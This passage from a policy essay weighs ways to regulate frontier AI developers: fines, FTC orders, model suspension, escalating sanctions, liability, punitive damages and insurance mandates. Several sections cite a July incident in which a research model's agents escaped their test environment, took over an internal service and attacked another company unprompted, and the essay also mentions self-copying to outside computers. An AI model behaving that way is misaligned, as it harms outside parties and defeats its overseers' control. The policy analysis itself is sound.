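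SB 53 would have given the state a weaker case. Officials had already concluded that the attack fell below the act's threshold for a reportable incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found every element of the act's deception clause open to dispute. They also object that such laws require officials to know what an incident report is supposed to tell them. Illinois uses the same definition, so its act would not have supported a stronger case.

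The state might still have argued that OpenAI broke its own safety framework, which SB 53 also punishes. But the penalty would have been at most $1 million for each breach, and the act's penalty section provides only for monetary penalties. The older laws allow court orders and disgorgement, and they don't require a threat of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, is investigating along similar lines. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and CBS News reported that it wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Congress has passed no new statute for this,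 and the FTC is using its long-standing power over unfair or deceptive practices.

That power is slow to produce fines. The FTC usually cannot impose a civil penalty for a first deceptive practice. Instead, it obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of the order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it, about 9% of its previous year's revenue. The same share of Example Lab's revenue would be $3.6 billion, enough to deter it even if it had only an 8% chance of having to pay. But seven years is a long time in this industry, so the FTC's early orders will be useful mainly if they require specific, checkable conduct from the start.

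### Powers to stop a model

A fine works only if the company can pay for the harm and somebody is left to collect. Neither condition would be met after the worst accidents that people in the industry fear, which is the main argument for powers to stop a model beforehand. Suspending a model can make sense even when disaster is unlikely. For example, a month's suspension that costs $300 million is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a $100 billion accident by more than 0.3 percentage points. Nobody can measure a difference that small, so the law should tie suspension to facts that officials can observe, such as agents acting outside their test environment.

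| Power | When it applies | Would it have reached the July research model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU corrective order or market restriction | Breach of the AI Act, or a serious concern about systemic risk | Probably not, since it was not on the market |
| Emergency suspension under the proposed FRONTIER Act | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Only if officials had known and had judged the danger that severe |
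| Licence before release | Before the public can use the model | No |
| Licence before training | Before a large training run | Yes, but before anyone could test it |
| Ban on superintelligence | When a system meets the legal definition | Unclear |

The European Commission can already require a provider to correct a breach, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. It can first hold a structured dialogue and make any commitments the provider offers binding. The argument for this approach is that officials act on evidence about a particular model and leave the rest of the industry alone. But its reach is limited. An order to withdraw a model from the European market would not stop its developer from using it in California, and a model whose weights are public cannot be recalled. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, told Mission Local that anyone can already download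 and alter countless open-source models.

Removing a model from a market also disrupts its users. In the spring of 2023 Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks, until it had made changes that included an age check. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky estimated that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half over the first two working days, then recovered. Use of tools to bypass internet blocks rose. The ban led to specific changes with only modest disruption, but people depend far more on AI now, and a sudden withdrawal could interrupt hospitals and businesses.

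Companies also hold products back to avoid legal trouble. Google opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU until July. Meta's assistant reached Europe in March 2025, about 18 months after its American launch. Privacy rules played a large part in both delays, and both came before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect, so they are a poor measure of that act's effect on releases. A delay can spare Europeans the faults that users elsewhere discover first. But delaying a model that is good at finding security holes can leave Europeans less safe, because their defenders go without it while attackers abroad may not.

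Licensing would require developers to get permission before they act, so officials would no longer have to find the problem in time. The best-known success of such a system is the American refusal to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide. Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence until the harm became clear, and she did not need to prove that the drug was dangerous.

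Licensing delays releases, and the losses from delay grow quickly. Suppose a government review replaced Example Lab's own test and cut the risk by the same amount, preventing $600 million in expected harm. With $50 million in direct costs and $10 million for each day of delay, the review would stop being worthwhile after 55 days. Drug reviews, by comparison, take many months. Licensing also favours companies that can afford the lawyers, and a lenient or captured licensing office would give unsafe models official approval.

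The timing of the licence matters as much, because there is no model to examine before training, and release is too late for models that stay inside the company. A possible compromise is the FDA's approach to human trials, in which a company must submit its plan before it gives a new drug to people and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. Frontier developers could likewise give notice before they test a strong model with its safeguards off or open it to hundreds of staff. Officials would have to object within a fixed time, so their delays could not hold up the work.

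WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to maintain ways of shutting their systems down. This requirement is necessary but would not have been enough in July, when OpenAI could have stopped its tests and staff decided to continue.

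Who should have the power to stop a model is in dispute. Anthropic has proposed a bill that would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to do so, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a power to block unsafe releases that companies could challenge in federal court, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). They were also considering whether to stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. President Trump had meanwhile suggested that existing powers were adequate. A single decision-maker spares companies conflicting orders, but if the commerce secretary refused to act, for political reasons or by mistake, no state could step in. A safer design would let the secretary suspend a model immediately for a short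 period, require a judge's approval to extend the suspension, and leave states free to act.

The furthest-reaching proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September. WLRN quotes a summary that defines superintelligence as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance", or that are capable enough to dominate humans. The argument for a ban is that if losing control of such a system could not be undone, no later fine or order would help, and developers could not learn by trial and error. A ban would also bind competitors, so no developer would lose by holding back.

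The definition is the first difficulty. Models already match or beat people at many kinds of mental work, and the magazine *Reason* objected in November that the act would criminalise today's AI. A developer might also discover only after building a system that it met the definition. Casar has since called a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority. Officials could observe this activity inside a company, but AI already writes most of the leading developers' code, so the law would have to specify how much AI help to allow.

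Without inspectors at home and abroad, a ban on superintelligence would mostly restrain the developers that intended to obey it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, went on to run a huge secret biological weapons programme. A ban would also prevent any advances in medicine and science that such systems could make, a loss that is as hard to estimate as the danger.

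### From advice to suspension

If regulators can impose only a small fine or a total shutdown, most cases will be too serious for the fine but not serious enough for the shutdown. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite recommend a pyramid of responses. Regulators start with persuasion, because many companies will cooperate. They use harsher measures only when a company does not, and return to milder ones when its conduct improves. As in bank supervision, the milder measures work because companies know that regulators can use the severe ones.

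For frontier developers, the steps might look like this.

| Response | When to use it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | The duty is unclear, or the company reported and fixed a minor fault | Written advice, shared with other developers without the company's name |
| Warning | A first test without a monitor | Proof of repair within 14 days |
| Corrective order | A missed deadline, or the same fault again | Binding changes that an outside team checks |
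| Fine | A breach that saved money, or a false answer | At least the gain divided by the chance of being caught |
| Restriction | Agents have acted outside their environment | No tests with safeguards off, and no wider internal use, until officials have checked the repair |
| Suspension | The company cannot show that it controls the model | All use and training stop for 14 days, or longer if a judge agrees |

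OpenAI would have received a warning after the agent reached the internet in late May, and a corrective order after the alert of 27 June. The discovery in early July that someone had taken over an internal service would have justified restricting the tests. Testing could not then have resumed on 7 July without an outside check. This assumes that officials had heard about each event within days, which no current law would have ensured.

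Some evidence suggests that escalating penalties works. Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer (2020) studied the EPA's practice of scrutinizing repeat violators of air pollution rules more closely and fining them more. They estimated that pollution damage would be 164% higher if the agency collected the same total in fines without escalating. The figure comes from a model of how plants decide to invest, not from an experiment, but the same incentive applies to AI developers, since a company that can still avoid the heaviest penalties has a reason to comply.

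Escalating sanctions one step at a time can be too slow. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black pointed out in 2008 that regulators may need to go straight to the strongest sanctions when a risk is catastrophic. An official who found a model copying itself to outside computers should suspend it that day, even if the company had a perfect compliance record. The law should therefore list a few events that justify immediate suspension, and officials should rehearse the procedure with each developer.

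The EU has most of these steps, but its strongest measures apply to models on the European market. California has a small fine and lawsuits by the attorney general, but no agency can order a repair. Giving an agency that power would cost little and would give the state an option between a letter and a lawsuit. Officials should watch for companies that collect several warnings for the same fault and for settlements smaller than what the company saved, because in both cases companies still profit from breaking the rules.

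## Using liability and insurance

Fines and suspensions depend on officials discovering that a company has done something wrong, while liability, the legal duty to compensate people for harm, requires only that someone is hurt and goes to court. If Example Lab expects to pay for any accident it causes, it has a reason to use everything it knows about its model to prevent one. Officials don't need to learn how likely the accident was or what a test would cost. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes this argument in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). Accidents are also usually harder to hide than skipped tests.

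### What a victim has to prove

Under negligence, the usual rule in American law, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. By the standard test, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents, so Example Lab would be negligent to skip its test. But the victims' lawyers would have to prove both figures in court, and the expected harm depends on a chance of catastrophe that nobody can measure. They would also have to name a specific precaution that would have prevented the injury. Weil's *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* (2024) points out that courts do not count "don't build the system" as one.

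Courts often judge whether a company was careful enough by what other companies do, which helps a developer whose rivals are equally careless. But following custom doesn't always protect a company. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat owner was liable for having no working radio, although most tugs had none, because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo. OpenAI would be in a similar position if someone sued it for negligence over the July attack, since it already ran monitors on most of its coding agents.

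Even a victim who proves carelessness must usually also show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. Example Lab's test cuts the chance of an accident from 1% to 0.4%, so it would have prevented 60% of accidents, and the victims would narrowly win. If the test cut the chance only to 0.6%, it would still be worth $400 million to society but would have prevented only 40% of accidents. The victims would then lose, and the company would pay nothing for skipping a worthwhile test.

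Strict liability avoids both problems because the developer pays for the harm no matter how careful it was. American law already applies it to activities such as blasting and keeping wild animals, and Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* sets out the argument for extending it to frontier AI. Courts could do this by deciding that training unpredictable models is abnormally dangerous, or a legislature could require it. The developer would then compare the cost of a precaution with its own estimate of the danger, and nobody would need to prove what reasonable care was. That estimate can draw on the developer's private knowledge, but strict liability does not correct it if it is too low.

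The insurance scholar Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects that strict liability could leave the public worse off. Many victims already have health insurance or other cover. If developers insure against the same injuries, customers pay for the duplicate cover through higher prices, which may cost them more than the extra safety is worth. This is a good reason to keep a negligence standard for everyday injuries. It matters less for a catastrophe, which ordinary policies may not cover, or may not cover in full.

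Strict liability also doesn't help a victim who can't show that a particular model caused the harm. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, give the example of an attacker who uses AI to find a software flaw and write the malicious code. The victim may never learn that the attacker used AI, or whose model it was.

Courts have sometimes relaxed this requirement. In 1980 California's highest court let women whose mothers had taken the drug DES seek damages from its manufacturers in proportion to their market share, because the women couldn't identify who had made the pills. The European Commission proposed a directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about risky AI systems. Courts could also sometimes have presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025.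 Under a narrower rule, courts could presume causation only when a developer had failed to keep the logs that would have settled the question.

### When the company cannot pay

Example Lab's test pays for itself only if the lab expects to lose at least about $58 billion from an accident. Even with strict liability and unlimited funds, the lab would skip the test if it thought the victims of a $100 billion accident had less than a 58% chance of winning their case. A company with less than $58 billion would skip it even if the victims were certain to win, because it cannot lose more than it has. No company would spend more on the test than 0.6% of what it could lose.

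| Most the company could lose | Most it would spend on the test |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | $6 million |
| $10 billion | $60 million |
| $58.3 billion | $350 million |
| $100 billion | $600 million |

In a 2019 paper, the economist Judson Boomhower studied what happens when companies can no longer escape their liabilities through bankruptcy. Texas had gradually introduced a rule requiring oil and gas producers to obtain financial guarantees against environmental costs. He found that about 5% of producers left the market immediately. They were mostly small, and more likely than others to have poor environmental records. Environmental outcomes, including groundwater contamination, then improved sharply. Texas officials could define the damage and estimate the cleanup cost, which is much harder to do for AI.

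Some harms are too large for any company to pay for. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and an AI disaster on that scale would bankrupt every developer. A company that expects to go bankrupt anyway has no financial reason to avoid further harm. Other harms are large in total but small for each victim. If AI-written scams took $50 each from ten million people, the total would be $500 million, but few victims would sue for $50, and fewer could show which model wrote the message.

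### Whether careful records help

If courts judge developers by whether they took reasonable care, a careful developer should want proof that it did. Kierans and colleagues argue that detailed safety records make accidents less likely and reduce the developer's legal exposure. Courts can look to voluntary standards when deciding what is reasonable, so following the US government's AI risk management framework may count in a developer's favour even though no law requires it. Kierans and colleagues cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records can reduce an operator's liability and make insurance easier to get. This evidence is expert opinion about what would happen, not a comparison of actual verdicts.

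Records can also hurt a careful company. An engineer's warning that managers considered and reasonably rejected may look damning to a jury after a disaster. Schwarcz and Wolff report that after cyberattacks, lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes don't want investigators to record which safeguards were in place, because victims could use the information in court. Developers will keep fuller records despite this risk if missing ones count against them. Strict liability weakens the argument of Kierans and colleagues, because proof of care would no longer be a defence. Good records could still help a developer buy insurance more cheaply.

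### Paying before the disaster

Some harms from AI could be too large for any company to compensate. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil proposes charging developers for the risk of such harms earlier, when a smaller accident reveals the same danger. Courts would add punitive damages to the victim's compensation to cover the larger harm the developer risked, so that developers expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause.

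Without a test, Example Lab expects $1 billion of harm and would bear only $100 million of it, so it ignores the other $900 million. If the same fault also has a 20% chance of causing a minor incident, such as a break-in that does $10 million of damage, a court could make up the difference by adding $4.5 billion in punitive damages after every such incident. The company would then expect to pay an extra $900 million (20% of $4.5 billion). If testing also cut the chance of a minor incident to 8%, that expected payment would fall to $360 million. Testing would save the company $540 million in punitive damages as well as the original $60 million. The total of $600 million equals the test's value to society, so the company would test.

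American law doesn't allow this yet. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and Weil acknowledges that no court has based them on harm that never happened. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation will rarely be constitutional, and $4.5 billion would be 450 times the compensation. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route, partly because it would warn developers in advance.

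The method also depends on minor incidents happening. Weil agreed, in replies to readers of his summary, that it would work badly if developers expected few warnings before a disaster, and that a developer might learn to prevent the small incidents without reducing the large danger. He would therefore award punitive damages only where the cheapest way to prevent the small harm would also reduce the large one. The failures behind the July attack seem to meet that condition, since monitors and secure test environments would also help against much worse escapes. But a court would have to estimate how closely the two risks are connected, which brings back some of the expert guesswork that liability was supposed to avoid.

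Other developers could also be made to contribute when one cannot pay for the harm it causes. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal for shared residual liability, modelled on the state associations that make surviving insurers cover a failed insurer's customers. If ten frontier developers took part and one that could pay only $1 billion caused $100 billion of harm, the other nine would owe $11 billion each. The careless developer would still lose only $1 billion, so the scheme works only if its rivals can inspect it and insist on changes. American nuclear operators accept a similar arrangement, but AI companies already face a lawsuit over an agreement to slow down and would want a law that clearly permits such pressure.

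*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government indemnify developers for disasters that no insurer can cover, and charge them fees based on risk. The government would set the fees by surveying experts, including the developers, with a scoring method designed to reward honest answers. Developers would pay whether or not a disaster happened, so the scheme would not depend on minor incidents. But every developer surveyed would gain from a low estimate, and the scoring method would have to outweigh that incentive.

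### How an insurer changes conduct

An insurer that covers Example Lab has a financial reason to check on it. The insurer can charge a lower premium for safer practices, inspect the company, refuse cover until the company fixes a fault, and refuse to pay if the company broke the policy's terms. It can also pay for research that makes all its customers safer. One study that Trout cites found that American drivers who let an insurer monitor them in exchange for a possible discount became 30% safer, though they were already safer than average when they signed up.

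Insurance can also make people less careful because somebody else will pay for the accident, a problem economists call moral hazard. In Trout's framework, whether insurance helps depends on how far below the right level of care the company was before it bought insurance, and on whether the insurer's efforts raise care by more than moral hazard lowers it. Insurers can therefore do the most good where pressures such as the race for market share have already pushed care too low. Trout expects the largest gains for rare catastrophes that hurt people other than the company's customers.

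Suppose an insurer agrees to pay the first $2 billion of the $10 billion that Example Lab expects to bear. If the premium is the same whether or not the company tests, testing saves it only $48 million instead of $60 million, so insurance weakens its incentive to test, a problem known as moral hazard. If the premium reflects the risk, testing lowers it by $12 million, which restores the original incentive. For a startup with only $500 million to lose, the same risk-priced policy raises the value of testing from $3 million to $15 million, because the insurer has money at stake that the startup lacks. All of these figures are far below the $350 million cost of the test. A $2 billion policy therefore gives companies a reason to take cheap precautions, but it would make the full test worthwhile only if the insurer made testing a condition of cover.

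In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) argues that insurers should replace the licensed auditors that some American legislators prefer, because an insurer has to pay for an accident, while an auditor who passes an unsafe company may lose a licence. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, without needing to judge the models. Weil also expects insurers to charge more when they can't tell how dangerous a model is, which would act as a tax on opacity. He concedes that premiums would hardly reflect the most extreme disasters, because those would bankrupt the insurer too. He therefore wants insurers to disclose their risk assessments and be liable for false ones, and wants officials to monitor the risks that premiums leave out.

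### The nuclear and cyber records

Nuclear power is Trout's best example. American utilities largely refused to build commercial reactors without affordable insurance, and in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required operators to carry insurance, limited their liability and promised government help with larger losses. Insurers formed a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, which still inspects plants and charges more for those it judges riskier. Its ratings match the federal regulator's findings and the industry's safety index fairly well.

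The pool may also have understood the danger better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers assumed one serious accident in about 400 years of running a reactor. The latest government report had estimated one in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure closer to the truth. But insurers may have charged extra for uncertainty or profit, which would make the accident rate they expected look higher than it was.

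The improvement in nuclear safety since then is also hard to credit to insurers, because federal inspectors work inside the plants and operators inspect one another. The insurers' own exposure has always been limited. Adjusted for inflation, the pool's coverage is little higher than it was in 1957.

Schwarcz and Wolff draw the opposite lesson from cyber insurance. Companies rarely had to report attacks, so insurers didn't know how often attacks happened or what they cost. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums. They usually judged a customer's security by questionnaire, and many avoided closer checks for fear of losing business to a less demanding rival. Premiums therefore depended mostly on a company's revenue and industry, and a company that improved its security often saved nothing. Insurers also had little evidence about which safeguards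 worked best. Schwarcz and Wolff expect these problems to be worse for AI, and think governments should concentrate on making companies report risks and incidents.

Trout replies that cyber insurers have priced the risk well overall. In 2017, the year of the costly WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, they paid out about 32 cents in claims for every dollar of premiums. He attributes their later losses mainly to the pandemic, when staff worked from home on less secure computers. But a profitable insurer may still have careless customers, and Trout accepts that the totals are weak evidence of whether each company paid the right price. Schwarcz and Wolff make the stronger case on whether insurance made companies more secure.

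Trout's *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026) argues that insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously and commonly require protections such as a second login step, and that even a crude premium that rises with the size of a company's operations makes rapid expansion more expensive. Trout agrees with Schwarcz and Wolff that insurers may spend money on lawyers instead of safety, but thinks mandatory disclosure and strict liability for catastrophes would limit this.

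Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in having a few large companies that one insurer could inspect closely. But its dangers change quickly, as they do in cybersecurity, whereas reactor inspectors don't have to examine a new design every few months. How insurers behave will therefore depend heavily on how legislators design the market.

### Trout's mandate

Trout proposes a narrow requirement for a few leading developers to insure against named catastrophes, with cover of roughly $2 billion or more. Insurers would need a high rating for financial strength and could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms. The rule would also ban pure captives, insurers that a business owns and uses only to insure itself, because a captive cannot be an independent check on its owner. He contrasts this with a broad requirement for many companies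 to carry perhaps $100 million of cover, under which insurers would compete for business, exclude the catastrophes and wait for losses to learn what to charge.

Insurers told Trout that they might cover up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the amount insured. He expects the market to fail for cover much beyond $500 million. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, which would return any surplus to them and could borrow their engineers. If the developers refused, the government could make insurance companies provide the cover through a joint pool.

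At a premium rate of 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost Example Lab $200 million a year, or 0.5% of its revenue. If the company could bring the rate down to 6% by testing properly and letting the insurer see the results, it would save $80 million a year. That is enough to cover the $50 million direct cost of testing, but not the $300 million cost of the delay.

Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, and a mandate would probably enlarge its market, though he says he finished the research before joining and that the company didn't fund it. He also prefers a mutual insurer, which might leave commercial insurers little of the catastrophe business.

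The proposal's weakest point is that the developers would own the insurer. They would all gain from low premiums and easy conditions, even if, as Trout argues, no single member would control it. He also warns that under negligence, a single insurer has a reason to keep industry standards low, since higher ones make its customers easier to sue. A mutual would therefore need to be paired with strict liability and have outside directors who could raise premiums against the members' wishes. Officials should suspect that it has become too lenient if it never refuses cover, or if premiums follow revenue and barely move when a company changes its safety practices.

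### What insurers offer now

Developers can buy only a fraction of the cover that Trout has in mind. The reinsurer Munich Re will pay at most $50 million under its policy for errors by AI models, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 *Wall Street Journal* article republished by Hindustan Times. The head of Testudo, a British AI insurer, said that the largest developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

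Ordinary business policies often don't mention AI, which leaves insurers and policyholders to argue about whether they cover it. Insurers are increasingly adding exclusions. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies in 49 states by mid-2026. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't mean it has. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposes the exclusions and says it will advise clients to look elsewhere.

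Insurers mainly fear many claims at once. An executive at the broker Aon, quoted in The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, said the industry could absorb one $400 million loss, but not thousands of claims caused by one AI provider's mistake.

Some specialist AI policies also have gaps where developers most need cover. Bloomberg Law notes that some exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which could rule out every frontier model. Others cover only a named model used for its declared purpose. Such a policy would probably not have covered OpenAI's July research model, which attacked a company without instructions to do so.

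*When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Stewarts, finds that the victim of such an attack may be better insured than the company that caused it. A typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access by a person or a program, so Hugging Face might have been able to claim. OpenAI's insurance against professional errors would generally pay only if somebody alleged that the company itself had done something wrong. If the victim's insurer pays and never recovers the money from the developer, the developer has no more reason to be careful than before.

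Investors might supply some of the missing money. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a fund and earn high interest, but lose some or all of it if a defined disaster happens. Developers would pay the interest, at a rate that rose or fell with an independent safety score. Reti and Weil estimate that five developers paying $10 million a year each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover at first. Reti runs a company that measures AI risk, so he could benefit financially if the bonds were widely adopted.

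That sum would cover at most 0.5% of Example Lab's $100 billion accident. A safety score used by investors could still be useful, because a low score would raise a developer's interest payments before an accident instead of after it. But the score would have to draw on the same tests, audits and incident reports that officials use, so a developer that hid a problem from officials could hide it from investors too.
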